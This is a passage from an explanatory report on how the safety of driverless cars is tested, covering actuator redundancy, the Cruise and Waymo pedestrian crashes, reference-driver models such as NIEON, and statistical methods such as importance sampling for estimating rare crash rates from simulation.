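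The inputs also imply that none of these arrangements comes close to meeting TTTech Auto's own limit of one failure in 100 million hours. In Kopetz's design, the monitor goes silent by itself about six times in a million hours, and 15% of the stored manoeuvres that follow fail. That alone produces an unsafe outcome about once in 1.1 million hours, roughly 90 times the allowed rate. Improving the last-resort manoeuvre may therefore reduce risk more than rearranging the channels.

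### Brakes, steering, power and computing

All four models end at the command to the actuators. A real car also needs hardware that can carry out that command when a part fails. In many ordinary cars, the driver is part of the backup, through a mechanical link to the steering and a hydraulic link to the brakes. A driverless car needs a second way to operate both the steering and the brakes. Vyas and Xu give the example of redundant brakes that can still stop the car if one system fails.

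Steering is hard to do without, even for a second or two. If a car loses its steering at 100 km/h in a bend with a radius of 500 metres and carries straight on, it is 0.8 metres off its path after one second and 3 metres off after two. Braking the wheels on one side harder than those on the other can turn the car a little, but a second steering motor gives far more control.

The copies also need separate batteries and cooling, or one short circuit or failed pump can disable both. *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (Julitz and Tordeux, 2022) reviews "M-out-of-N" computer layouts, which keep working as long as at least *M* of their *N* units do. A two-out-of-three computer, for example, survives the failure of one unit. Backup computers, like redundant sensors, need their own regular checks.

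The sensible minimal risk manoeuvre depends on what still works. If the car has lost only a spare computer, it can drive on to the next exit. If the main channel has failed but the fallback can still detect traffic and steer, the car can pull over to the hard shoulder. With no usable perception, it can only brake along the last path it planned and switch on its hazard lights. Pulling over removes the car from traffic, but the car has to judge its surroundings correctly to do it safely.

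### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car got that judgement wrong. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate, and Koopman used Exponent's published analysis to reconstruct the crash. Stanford CIS (2024) cautions that the analysis is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants.

| Seconds from impact | What happened |
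|---|---|
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits a pedestrian at 21.7 mph. |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car sends its first braking and steering commands. |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph and classifies the collision as a side impact. |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop, with her underneath. |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over. |
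| 5.8 | It detects wheel slip and begins to slow down. |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph. |

Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her", but Exponent calculated that braking at the moment she entered the lane would have avoided any contact. Instead, the car sped up slightly.

The car dragged the pedestrian because it had misclassified the collision. According to NHTSA's recall record, the Collision Detection Subsystem selected between pulling over and staying put based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Just before the impact, the car's own bodywork hid most of the pedestrian from the lidars used to classify the collision. Only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, was in view, according to the report as quoted by The Autopian. The subsystem classified the collision as a side impact, so the car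 pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the car failed to recognise that it was already in the outermost lane.

More sensors would not obviously have helped. A wide-angle camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so this was a functional insufficiency. A much cruder check, on whether the wheels were turning as they should, ended the dragging. Without it, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres.

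Remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their permission to move. A remote assistant can also be wrong, as one was about a school bus, but waiting for an answer would at least have kept the car still while a person looked at the video. According to NHTSA, the recall covered 950 vehicles, and Cruise changed the software.

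Pulling over had a sensible purpose, because stranded robotaxis had already angered the city. But after a collision with a pedestrian, blocking a lane is far less harmful than driving off while she is under the car. Chow and colleagues' burden of proof would suit this situation well. If the car had needed positive evidence that the space in front of and beneath it was clear, lidars with a blocked view could not have supplied it, and the car would have stayed where it was.

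## How are simulated tests built, and what counts as a pass?

Exponent determined whether the Cruise car would still have hit the pedestrian if she had moved exactly as she did but the car had braked as she entered its lane. Developers use simulation to test thousands of such hypothetical cases, with the car's own software making the decisions. They must choose which parts of each situation to record and which to compute, which situations to include, and which results count as a pass.

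### What is real and what is computed

| Kind of simulation | Taken from the real world | Computed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Sensor data and everyone's movements | The new software's decisions | Nobody reacts if the car behaves differently this time |
| Simulated road users | The map, often the starting positions | How other people drive and walk | Only as realistic as the model of their behaviour |
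| Simulated sensors | The map and the sensors' known range and noise | Images, laser points and radar echoes | Can omit noise that confuses real detectors |
| Neural reconstruction | Camera and lidar data from one drive | The same scene from new positions | Breaks down far from the recorded route |
| Generative world model | Training videos, sometimes a starting clip | The whole scene | Can produce scenes that look right but are wrong |

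Many tests mix these approaches. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a programme that relies mainly on sensor data from a closed test track. Staff act out a conflict at a safe distance, using mannequins where people would be at risk. Engineers then change the positions or speeds in the recording to make the conflict more dangerous. They use fully simulated sensor data for situations that are too fast to stage or need something the track lacks, such as a tram.

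In every simulated test, Waymo runs the same perception, prediction and planning software as on the road. The simulator doesn't run in real time, so the software could finish its calculations before the next sensor data arrived, making the simulated car react faster than a real one. To prevent this, Waymo delays each piece of software by the 95th percentile of its running time on the road.

Neural reconstruction lets the tested car move further from its recorded path. One common method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents a scene as a very large number of small, coloured, partly transparent blobs, which software can render from a new viewpoint. But if the new route differs too much from the original, the simulated cameras face surfaces that the real cameras never recorded, and the image becomes badly distorted.

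A generative world model fills such gaps with what it has learned from other video. Developers including the chipmaker NVIDIA (Cosmos) and the British company Wayve (GAIA) have built generative models for driving. Waymo (2026) introduced one in February, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that produces matching camera and lidar data. Engineers can steer it with driving commands, a layout of the road and its traffic, or a written description, and it can convert ordinary dashcam footage into what a Waymo car would sense. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant, but its announcement gives no measurements of their accuracy. The accuracy of the elephant scene is hard to check because no Waymo car has recorded real lidar data of an elephant in the road for comparison.

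### From a sentence to a single test

Test engineers commonly describe a scenario at three levels, a scheme from the German research project PEGASUS. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "A slower car in the next lane cuts in front of the driverless car and brakes." A logical scenario gives each quantity a range, and a concrete scenario gives each a single value. The numbers below are invented.

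| Parameter | Logical scenario | One concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the driverless car | 30–60 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Speed of the other car | 20–50 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Gap when the other car crosses the lane line | 5–40 m | 15 m |
| Duration of the lane change | 2–6 s | 3 s |
| Other car's braking once it crosses the line | 0–6 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| Road grip (friction coefficient) | 0.4–0.9 | 0.8 |

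To run the test, an engineer also has to choose a stretch of road, the starting positions and the shape of the other car. The simulator should make the other car cut in when the gap between the cars reaches the intended size, rather than at a fixed time, because the gap at that time will be different if the driverless car has slowed down.

If the driverless car brakes with the delay and deceleration that the EU regulation assumes, it stops about 3 metres behind the other car. If it starts braking half a second later, it hits the other car at a closing speed of about 21 km/h. This test can therefore distinguish a quick response from a slow one, which a test with a 40-metre gap could not.

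The number of possible tests grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With ten values for each of the six parameters, there are 10⁶ combinations. Adding four more parameters, perhaps for the weather and a parked van, raises the total to 10¹⁰. At 20 seconds each, those tests would take more than 6,000 years of simulated driving.

Engineers can reduce the number of tests by choosing combinations selectively. With five values per parameter, the cut-in has 15,625 combinations, but 25 well-chosen tests can include every pair of values at least once. These tests could still miss a failure that needs three conditions together, such as a short gap, hard braking and a slippery road. Waymo divides the possibilities into segments and chooses representative cases, so it can ignore details that shouldn't matter. When a car pulls out of a driveway into the nearest lane, for example, Kusano and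 colleagues expect the same result whether the road has two lanes in that direction or five. This engineering judgement is plausible, but if it is wrong, the tests that could show the error have been left out.

### Where the situations come from

Waymo's engineers use expert analysis to draw up a first list of test scenarios. They combine types of road user, starting and ending positions, manoeuvres and traffic controls, then remove combinations that can't produce a conflict or that lie outside the operational design domain (ODD). They also add complications such as a blocked view, a steep hill or low sun.

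Crash records show whether the list omits any known type of crash. But police reports contain little about the seconds before impact, and many minor crashes have no police report. Waymo therefore also takes realistic speeds and accelerations from studies in which volunteers drove cars fitted with cameras and sensors for long periods.

Fleet logs reveal situations the experts didn't think of. When Waymo prepared to expand from suburban Chandler, Arizona, to San Francisco and central Phoenix, it measured how street life differed. Its cars met eight to nine times as many pedestrians, and groups of more than 20 were 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in Chandler. Scooter and skateboard riders passing both close and fast were 17 times as common. Engineers responded with new tests, including a pedestrian who breaks out of a crowd, a scooter rider who suddenly leaves a crosswalk, and a person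 who jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

An automated search can use the result of each test to choose the next. In the cut-in example, it might shorten the gap from 15 metres to 13 and then to 11, where the car crashes. This places the limit near 12 metres after a few runs. The search finds failures efficiently, but only by varying the parameters it was given. It can also waste runs on crashes that no driver could avoid.

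### What "coverage" can mean

A developer who reports that the tests cover 95% of the ODD has to specify what the percentage measures. It might be the share of listed road features and manoeuvres that have at least one test, or the share of possible combinations of parameter values that have been tested. Both totals are known only because engineers wrote the list. In *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), Op den Camp and de Gelder of the Dutch research institute TNO call the number of situations a car may meet "virtually infinite". They propose linking Europe's separate scenario databases so that a developer can search them all at once. An EU project called SYNERGIES is still developing measures of how well the combined set covers an ODD.

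Another approach is to track how often new types of event still appear. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method from the 1950s, puts the probability that the next event will be of an unseen type at about *N*₁/*N*, where *N* is the number of events so far and *N*₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. If a fleet has recorded 5,000 conflicts, and 50 types have occurred only once, then by this estimate about 1% of future conflicts will be of a type not yet in the library. This provides a way to measure Waymo's claim that its library "converges to a representative set". But the result depends on how finely engineers sort the types, and it applies only while conditions stay the same. A library that was representative of Chandler would not be representative of San Francisco, with its crowds. The estimate also does not measure how dangerous the unseen types would be.

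### Fixed rules and a reference driver

The simplest pass criterion is a fixed rule. The EU formula from the first section can serve as one for the cut-in if the closing speed replaces the car's own speed. If the other car holds its speed of 40 km/h, the driverless car approaches it at 5.6 metres per second, and the threshold is a time to collision of 0.71 seconds, or a gap of 4 metres. The driverless car fails if it crashes after a cut-in at 15 metres, but not if the cut-in was at 3 metres.

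Such a rule is easy to check, but regulations also contain broader requirements. Op den Camp and de Gelder cite the UN rules for automated lane keeping, which forbid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Testing this requires a definition of "preventable", which a reference driver model provides by computing what a competent human would have achieved in the same situation.

Waymo's established model is NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". It represents a driver who is always sober and never looks away, which no real person manages. A comparison works as follows:

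1. The model starts with the speed and position of the car under test. It inherits that car's behaviour before the conflict, as Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues explain in *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system*, so the comparison covers only the reaction.
2. Engineers determine when the surprising event begins and when it has become clear. The time between the two is the ramp-up time.
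3. The response time is a constant plus a multiple of the ramp-up time, fitted to data from attentive human drivers. With an invented constant of 0.4 seconds and a multiple of 0.6, the model responds after 0.52 seconds to a child who appears within 0.2 seconds, and after 1.6 seconds to a car that drifts over for 2 seconds.
4. The simulator tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best outcome.
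5. If there is still a collision, an injury model estimates the probability that someone is seriously hurt.

Choosing the best of three manoeuvres favours the model, since a human has to pick one without knowing how it will turn out. Waymo sets the constant in step 3, and a larger value makes the reference driver slower and the test easier. Kusano and colleagues state that the constant is smaller for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, so the standard is stricter for those conflicts.

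Waymo sorts its scenarios into groups by type of conflict. To pass, the ADS must do at least as well as NIEON in each group at avoiding both collisions and events with a high probability of serious injury. For a child pedestrian, "high" means 1.5% or more, compared with 10% for an adult. To check that a group is informative, engineers run NIEON with several response times. If slower versions don't crash significantly more often, the scenarios are too easy or too hard, so they add others.

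Because the scenarios are scored as a group, the ADS can pass despite crashing in some that NIEON avoids. If NIEON crashes in 20 of 100 scenarios and the ADS in 15, the ADS passes, even if NIEON avoided five of those 15. The test also excludes sensor failures and any later crash caused by the car's evasive manoeuvre, such as swerving into another lane. The scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur, so a pass does not give a crash rate.

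### Fatal crashes in Chandler

*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) describes how Waymo tested its software on simulated reconstructions of real fatal crashes. Waymo started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017 and kept 72 after dropping those with missing records, unsuitable vehicles or roads outside the service's operating conditions. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing who would use the results.

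The simulator then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software. It adjusted the timing so that the two vehicles would still have collided if neither reacted. Otherwise, a Waymo car obeying the speed limit might have arrived after the danger had passed. The other vehicle took no evasive action. Each case ran five times, and the study counted the worst result.

| Role given to the Waymo car | Simulations | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
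|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator, who made the first unexpected move | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder, who had to react | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The initiator result is less impressive than it looks, because those drivers ran red lights, drifted off the road or turned across traffic, and a car programmed not to do these things will not repeat their crashes. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that the study could not test for mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

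The responder result is more informative. The Waymo car avoided all ten pedestrians who crossed its path or were in its lane. In the four crashes that became less severe, another vehicle turned left in front of the Waymo car, and its impact speed fell by 19% to 66%. In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit it from behind. But the reconstructions rarely included other traffic that could have blocked the view, and the simulated sensors always performed at their average level. Slightly different inputs could have turned some of the avoided crashes into collisions.

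Without a reference driver, the study could compare Waymo only with people who had crashed, some of whom may have been drunk or distracted. A follow-up by Scanlon and colleagues, which SAE International published in April 2026, adds NIEON as the reference driver. In 16 conflicts from the same crashes, the Waymo car avoided 12 collisions and NIEON avoided 10. Waymo reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%. Waymo had already reported the 84% figure in 2022, so these are not new tests of its current software. A difference of two collisions in 16 is too small to show much, although Waymo's injury risk was lower in every case. The gap between NIEON and the original drivers is larger, and it suggests that sober, attentive drivers would have prevented most of these fatal collisions.

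The number 16 matches the 39 responder cases minus the three rear-end crashes and the 20 cases in which the Waymo car avoided danger without an urgent manoeuvre. Those 20 can't be used to compare Waymo with NIEON because no conflict arose. A comparison limited to reactions therefore leaves out much of the benefit of Waymo's careful driving in Chandler, and such a comparison can also miss careless driving.

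### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. Waymo published its account five days later in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). In March, the NTSB released preliminary facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

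| | Waymo | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Speed before braking | About 17 mph | 17 mph |
| Speed at impact | Under 6 mph | Not given |
| Attentive human's speed at impact | About 14 mph, according to its model | No comparison |
| The child's path | Suddenly, from behind a tall SUV | Rapidly, between the car she had just left and a stopped Chevrolet Suburban |
| Place | Santa Monica | School zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone |

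Waymo called the difference between 14 and 6 mph a demonstration of "the material safety benefit of the Waymo Driver". If both speeds are right, the benefit is real, because an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14. But Waymo did not name the model or publish its inputs. If it works like NIEON, the comparison depends on several assumptions:

- **Approach speed.** The human driver also arrives at 17 mph.
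- **Visibility.** Waymo's car has sensors on its roof, while a person looks through the windscreen, so the model needs a separate estimate of when a person could first have seen the girl.
- **Response time.** If both drivers brake at 7 m/s², the whole difference between 6 and 14 mph comes from the human braking about 0.3 seconds later. A response just 0.1 seconds faster would reduce the human's impact speed to about 12 mph.
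- **Evasive action.** The model has to assume how hard the human brakes and whether they steer.
- **Waymo's own impact speed**, which the NTSB has not yet confirmed.

The approach speed matters most. Braking equally hard over the same distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, in this case at least 17² − 6² = 253. A car approaching at √253, or about 16 mph, would have stopped just as it reached her, assuming she stepped out when the car was at the same point. By Waymo's figures, driving slightly more than 1 mph slower could have prevented the collision.

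The main dispute is whether a careful driver would have gone that slowly. Koopman argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a child emerging between vehicles is an ordinary event at school drop-off time, and that models of this kind leave out the caution a driver should show before seeing the child. Quick reactions are only part of safe driving. He told Axios for *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have faster reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. NHTSA, which is also investigating, recorded other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. The NTSB describes the vehicles beside the girl as a queue at a stop sign, but either a queue or double-parked vehicles would have given a driver reason to slow down. The car was already 8 mph below the limit, which counts in Waymo's favour, though it had also just turned a corner.

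Waymo's newer reference driver, ReD, could address this objection. Waymo (2026) announced it in June, after developing it with Delft University of Technology. ReD is based on active inference, a neuroscience theory that people act to minimise surprise. It continually updates its estimate of what other road users may do, rather than computing one response time, and chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. It can also slow down before any conflict begins. According to *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2026), the model closely reproduces the timing and choice of drivers' manoeuvres in two driving-simulator studies. Those results support it as a model of how people react, but provide less evidence about how much a careful driver slows down outside a school. To judge the Santa Monica crash, investigators would have to start ReD well before the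 girl appeared and let it choose its own speed. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers could try this if they had the car's recordings.

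## How can simulation estimate the rate of rare crashes?

Neither a pass against a reference driver nor a list of failures gives a crash rate. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) cites a program called DoppelTest that generated 330 scenarios, 52 of which (16%) ended in a crash. The program searched for dangerous scenarios instead of choosing them at their real frequency, so the 16% doesn't measure how often the car would crash in traffic. It doesn't measure the number of separate faults either, because only four of the crashes were distinct and the other 48 differed from them only in objects that didn't affect the car's decisions.

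To estimate a crash rate, engineers need an exposure model, which gives the probability of each situation the car may meet in its operational design domain (ODD). The simplest method, plain Monte Carlo simulation, draws situations at random from this model, simulates them and counts the crashes.

### The cost of random sampling

If each run has a crash probability *p*, the estimate from *n* runs has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Dividing by *p* gives the relative standard error, which for small *p* is

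relative standard error ≈ 1/√(*np*)

If each of *n* independent simulated runs has a small probability *p* of a crash, the expected number of crashes is *np*, and the relative standard error of the estimated crash rate is about 1/√(*np*). A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires about 100 crashes, however rare they are. With a crash probability of 10⁻⁶ per run, that takes 10⁸ runs, or about 63 years of simulated driving if each run lasts 20 seconds. The next software release needs its own estimate.

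In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) simulated a car with a noisy sensor crossing a junction with one other vehicle. When the other vehicle came from the south, 707.2 million runs produced 1,028 crashes, a rate of 1.45 × 10⁻⁶ per run. Simulating this case and three easier ones took three weeks on a computer cluster, although each run had only two vehicles and 24 time steps. Simulating a complete driving system in city traffic needs far more computing per run.

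### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Let *P*(*x*) be the real probability of situation *x*, *q*(*x*) the probability with which the test draws it, and *A*(*x*) a variable that equals 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) leaves the crash probability unchanged:

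*p* = Σ *P*(*x*) *A*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *A*(*x*)

The right-hand side is the average of *A*(*x*) × *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over situations drawn with probability *q*. Engineers can therefore estimate *p* from *n* such runs as

*p* ≈ (1/*n*) Σ *W*(*xᵢ*) *A*(*xᵢ*), where *W*(*x*) = *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

Suppose one cut-in in 10,000 has a very short gap, and the car crashes in 1% of those and in no others. The true crash probability is 10⁻⁶ per cut-in. The engineers give half of their 20,000 runs a very short gap:

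| Gap | Real probability | Share of test runs | Weight | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very short | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 100 |
| Any other | 0.9999 | 0.5 | About 2 | 0 |

The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 10⁻⁶, with a relative standard error of about 10%. Plain simulation would need 5,000 times as many runs to reach the same precision.

### Precise but wrong

In the same example, the estimate could be wrong without any sign of it in the results. If very short gaps actually make up one in 2,000 cut-ins, the true crash probability is 5 × 10⁻⁶. The engineers still get 10⁻⁶ with a standard error of 10%, because they calculated the weight from the wrong probability. More runs would reduce the standard error without correcting the estimate.

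Leaving a region unsampled causes a similar error. Suppose one cut-in in 100,000 involves a motorcycle at an ordinary distance, and the car hits half of them. The true crash probability rises to 6 × 10⁻⁶. If the test never draws motorcycles, the estimate stays at 10⁻⁶. If it draws them at their natural frequency within the 10,000 ordinary runs, there is a 95% chance that no motorcycle crash occurs and the estimate is again 10⁻⁶. Otherwise, a single crash with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 10⁻⁴, roughly 17 times too high. Sampling at the natural frequency is unbiased, meaning it gives the right answer on average over many repetitions, but almost every individual estimate is badly wrong. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) describes how, in general, the weights vary widely and the estimate becomes inaccurate when the sampling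 probabilities fit the real failures poorly.

Long drives make the weights harder to control, because the weight of a whole drive is the product of the ratios for every choice that every other road user makes. If 1,000 choices each contribute a ratio of 1.1 or 0.9 with equal chance, the average weight is 1 but the median is only about 0.007, so a few runs dominate the result.

### Multilevel splitting

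Multilevel splitting avoids these weights by dividing one rare event into several common ones. It needs a measure of how close each run came to a crash, such as the smallest distance between the two vehicles. The *Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes the method as a chain of conditional probabilities, which engineers can estimate as follows:

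1. Draw a set of runs from the exposure model and keep the 10% that came closest to a crash. Their largest distance becomes the first level.
2. Make small random changes to the runs kept, and accept a change only if the new run stays within the level. Unlikely changes must be accepted less often, so that the runs keep their real proportions.
3. Set a new level that 10% of the new runs reach, and repeat until the distance is zero.
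4. Multiply the fractions. If a tenth of the runs passes each of six levels, the crash probability is 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶.

A relative standard error of 10% would take about 32,000 runs in total if the runs at each level were independent. The real number is higher because each new run resembles the one it came from. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) applies an adaptive version of the method to driving and argues that it can find several unrelated kinds of failure without a prior model of where they lie. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) already use similar techniques but said that scenarios with many parameters are still difficult.

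The distance measure must also guide the search towards crashes. Suppose a car keeps well clear of everyone it detects but fails to detect people in yellow clothing. The runs with the smallest distances may all involve people in other colours on narrow streets, and small changes to those runs won't produce one with a person in yellow.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing uses a search algorithm to look for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure, as formulated in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019). *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method, first developed for aircraft collision avoidance, to a car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian crossing.

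The search returns a crash and the probability of that particular sequence. It doesn't give the total probability of a crash, because it doesn't count how many other sequences also end in one. If each sequence has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, the total is 10⁻⁹ for ten sequences and 10⁻⁶ for 10,000. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, also found that the search tends to return the same types of failure repeatedly, and crashes that no driver could have avoided. They reduced both problems by building knowledge of driving into the search. The crashes it finds can still help estimate the rate, because they suggest which situations importance sampling should draw more often.

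Wang and colleagues tried to capture the whole range of crashes, not just the most likely ones. They trained a generative model to produce sensor errors that lead to a collision, and used their 707 million random runs as a reference to check whether the mix of generated crashes was realistic. Training for that case took 16 hours on one graphics card.

### Training traffic to be dangerous

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) is the best-known demonstration of importance sampling on complete drives. It starts with a traffic model based on recordings of drivers in Michigan. Every tenth of a second, the model gives each simulated vehicle a probability for each manoeuvre. A separate calculation identifies the vehicle most likely to cause a crash with the car under test, and a neural network sets the probability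 that this vehicle makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. All the other vehicles drive normally, so their ratios equal 1 and the weight stays manageable.

The network learned by trial and error. Its training penalised crashes that had large weights, because these make the estimate noisy. Most moments in traffic carry no information about crashes, so the researchers removed them (99.78% of the time steps in the basic experiment). They collected the training data from traffic with a fixed 1% chance of a dangerous move. For comparison, they trained another network only on traffic that it controlled itself. The estimated crash rate was then too low, because that network received no penalty for types of crash that it never caused.

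The table compares the number of runs needed for a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 30%.

| Test | Plain simulation | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
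| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

To check the method, Feng and colleagues ran the 400-metre test 234 million times with normal traffic and found a crash rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per run. With the trained traffic, the rate was 3.21 × 10⁻³, about 20,000 times higher. After weighting, the rates for each type of crash agreed within the precision of the test. That precision was modest because the runs with normal traffic produced only about 37 crashes, too few to detect an error much smaller than a third.

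The evidence for the larger speed-ups on the test tracks is weaker. In those tests, a real car running Autoware, an open-source automated driving system (ADS), drove among virtual vehicles. The researchers simplified the traffic models to make the demonstration practical, and nobody could drive 20 million laps to check the result. The check in simulation supports a roughly thousandfold speed-up, but it shows agreement with plain simulation, not with real roads.

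### A crash rate for Autoware

The same research group has since applied the approach to a newer version of the software. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this version on a virtual copy of the University of Michigan's test town, with traffic lights, roundabouts and a main road. The traffic came from an open-source simulator that Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe in *TeraSim*. About 3,500 laps took 936 hours on several cloud computers, so 10⁸ laps would take about 3,000 years at that pace.

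The estimated rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 330 miles. Human drivers in Michigan crash about once every 333,000 miles, so Autoware's crash rate was about 1,000 times higher. The laps also exposed faults in its driving. The car did not yield to aggressive drivers entering a roundabout, where it had the right of way, and in one small roundabout it got stuck after replanning its path around another vehicle. Autoware's developers fixed the second fault after the researchers reported it.

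In a separate test of 14 basic skills, the software passed six. It hit a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk in 79% of 33 cases, but the researchers chose those cases to cover several levels of danger. Only the crash rate from the laps accounts for how often dangerous situations arise.

Moderate errors in the simulation could not explain a thousandfold gap, so the study is good evidence that this software was not ready for public roads. It is weaker evidence of the exact crash rate, because the simulation bypassed perception and gave the software the true position of every vehicle. The estimate therefore excludes crashes caused by missed pedestrians or sensor faults. For a car with a crash rate close to a human's, errors in the exposure model could also determine whether it appears safer or more dangerous than a human driver.

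### Errors in the exposure model

Every rate estimate assumes that the exposure model is right. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) makes this assumption explicit by defining the probability of failure relative to an "operational likelihood model". A proof that importance sampling is unbiased therefore shows only that its estimates have the same average as those from plain simulation with the same model.

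To support their model, Liu and colleagues report that simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ times per mile, close to the 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ in Michigan's records. But they had tuned the model to crash records, so the match shows that the tuning worked and is not an independent test. The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), explains that each simulated driver sometimes overlooks a nearby vehicle. The researchers adjusted the probability of each kind of human error until the mix of simulated crashes resembled the real one.

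Even a perfect match on human crashes can leave the rate for a driverless car badly wrong. Two invented traffic models show why:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Another driver makes a dangerous error | Once per 1,000 miles | Once per 100,000 miles |
| A human fails to avoid the crash | 0.3% of the time | 30% of the time |
| Human crash rate per mile | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Rate for a driverless car that fails 10% of the time | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |

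The car is 33 times worse than a human driver in the first model and three times better in the second. Researchers need data on near misses as well as crashes to tell the models apart, but any set of recordings contains few of the worst errors.

A more basic objection is that the model leaves some situations out altogether. Feng and colleagues list six layers of a driving environment and acknowledge that they mainly modelled two, road geometry and moving objects, and left out weather. If a model's traffic lights always work, no number of runs will produce a blackout like the one that stopped Waymo's cars in San Francisco.

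Liu and colleagues can answer part of this objection. The encounter that left Autoware stuck in the roundabout was unscripted and arose from ordinary vehicles interacting over a whole lap. Continuous traffic can therefore produce missing combinations of familiar events, but not events that depend on something the model leaves out.

Developers can also vary the uncertain probabilities and report how much the crash rate changes. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) uses this kind of sensitivity analysis to identify the most important parameters, and treats the calculated rate as an initial claim to combine with other evidence. For unknown situations, a developer could add an allowance based on the Good–Turing estimate. If a fleet has one conflict per 1,000 miles, 1% of conflicts are of unseen types, and the car crashes in a tenth of those, the allowance is one crash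 per million miles. The one-in-ten figure has to be a guess, because no one has tested the car in those situations.

Real drives can correct some of the remaining error. *Sim2Val* (2025) paired recorded drives with simulations of the same events and used the differences to adjust the simulated results. For the closest distance at intersections, 138 paired events gave the same precision as 807 real ones without simulation. But engineers can measure that distance on every drive, whereas a crash rate would need pairs that include crashes. The recordings also contain only what the cars met, so if no drive included a blackout, pairing cannot show how the car would handle one.

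## When does a simulated result hold on the road?

A developer who reports a simulated crash rate, or a pass against a reference driver, assumes that the real car would have done what the simulated one did. Researchers use the term "reality gap" for the difference between a simulated run and the same run in the real world. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this gap can make a test misleading. A simulator that is easier to drive in than the real world hides real failures and gives the developer false confidence. A harder one produces false alarms, and engineers spend their time on faults that exist only in the simulator.

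Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and the road. About three quarters propose ways to narrow it, but only 61 report more than one kind of measurement, such as detection accuracy and how the car then drove. Most of the studies therefore can't show whether a better simulated image makes the test result more accurate.

The gap between simulation and the road has four main parts: sensor data, vehicle motion, the behaviour of other road users, and the software and its timing.

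### Sensor data

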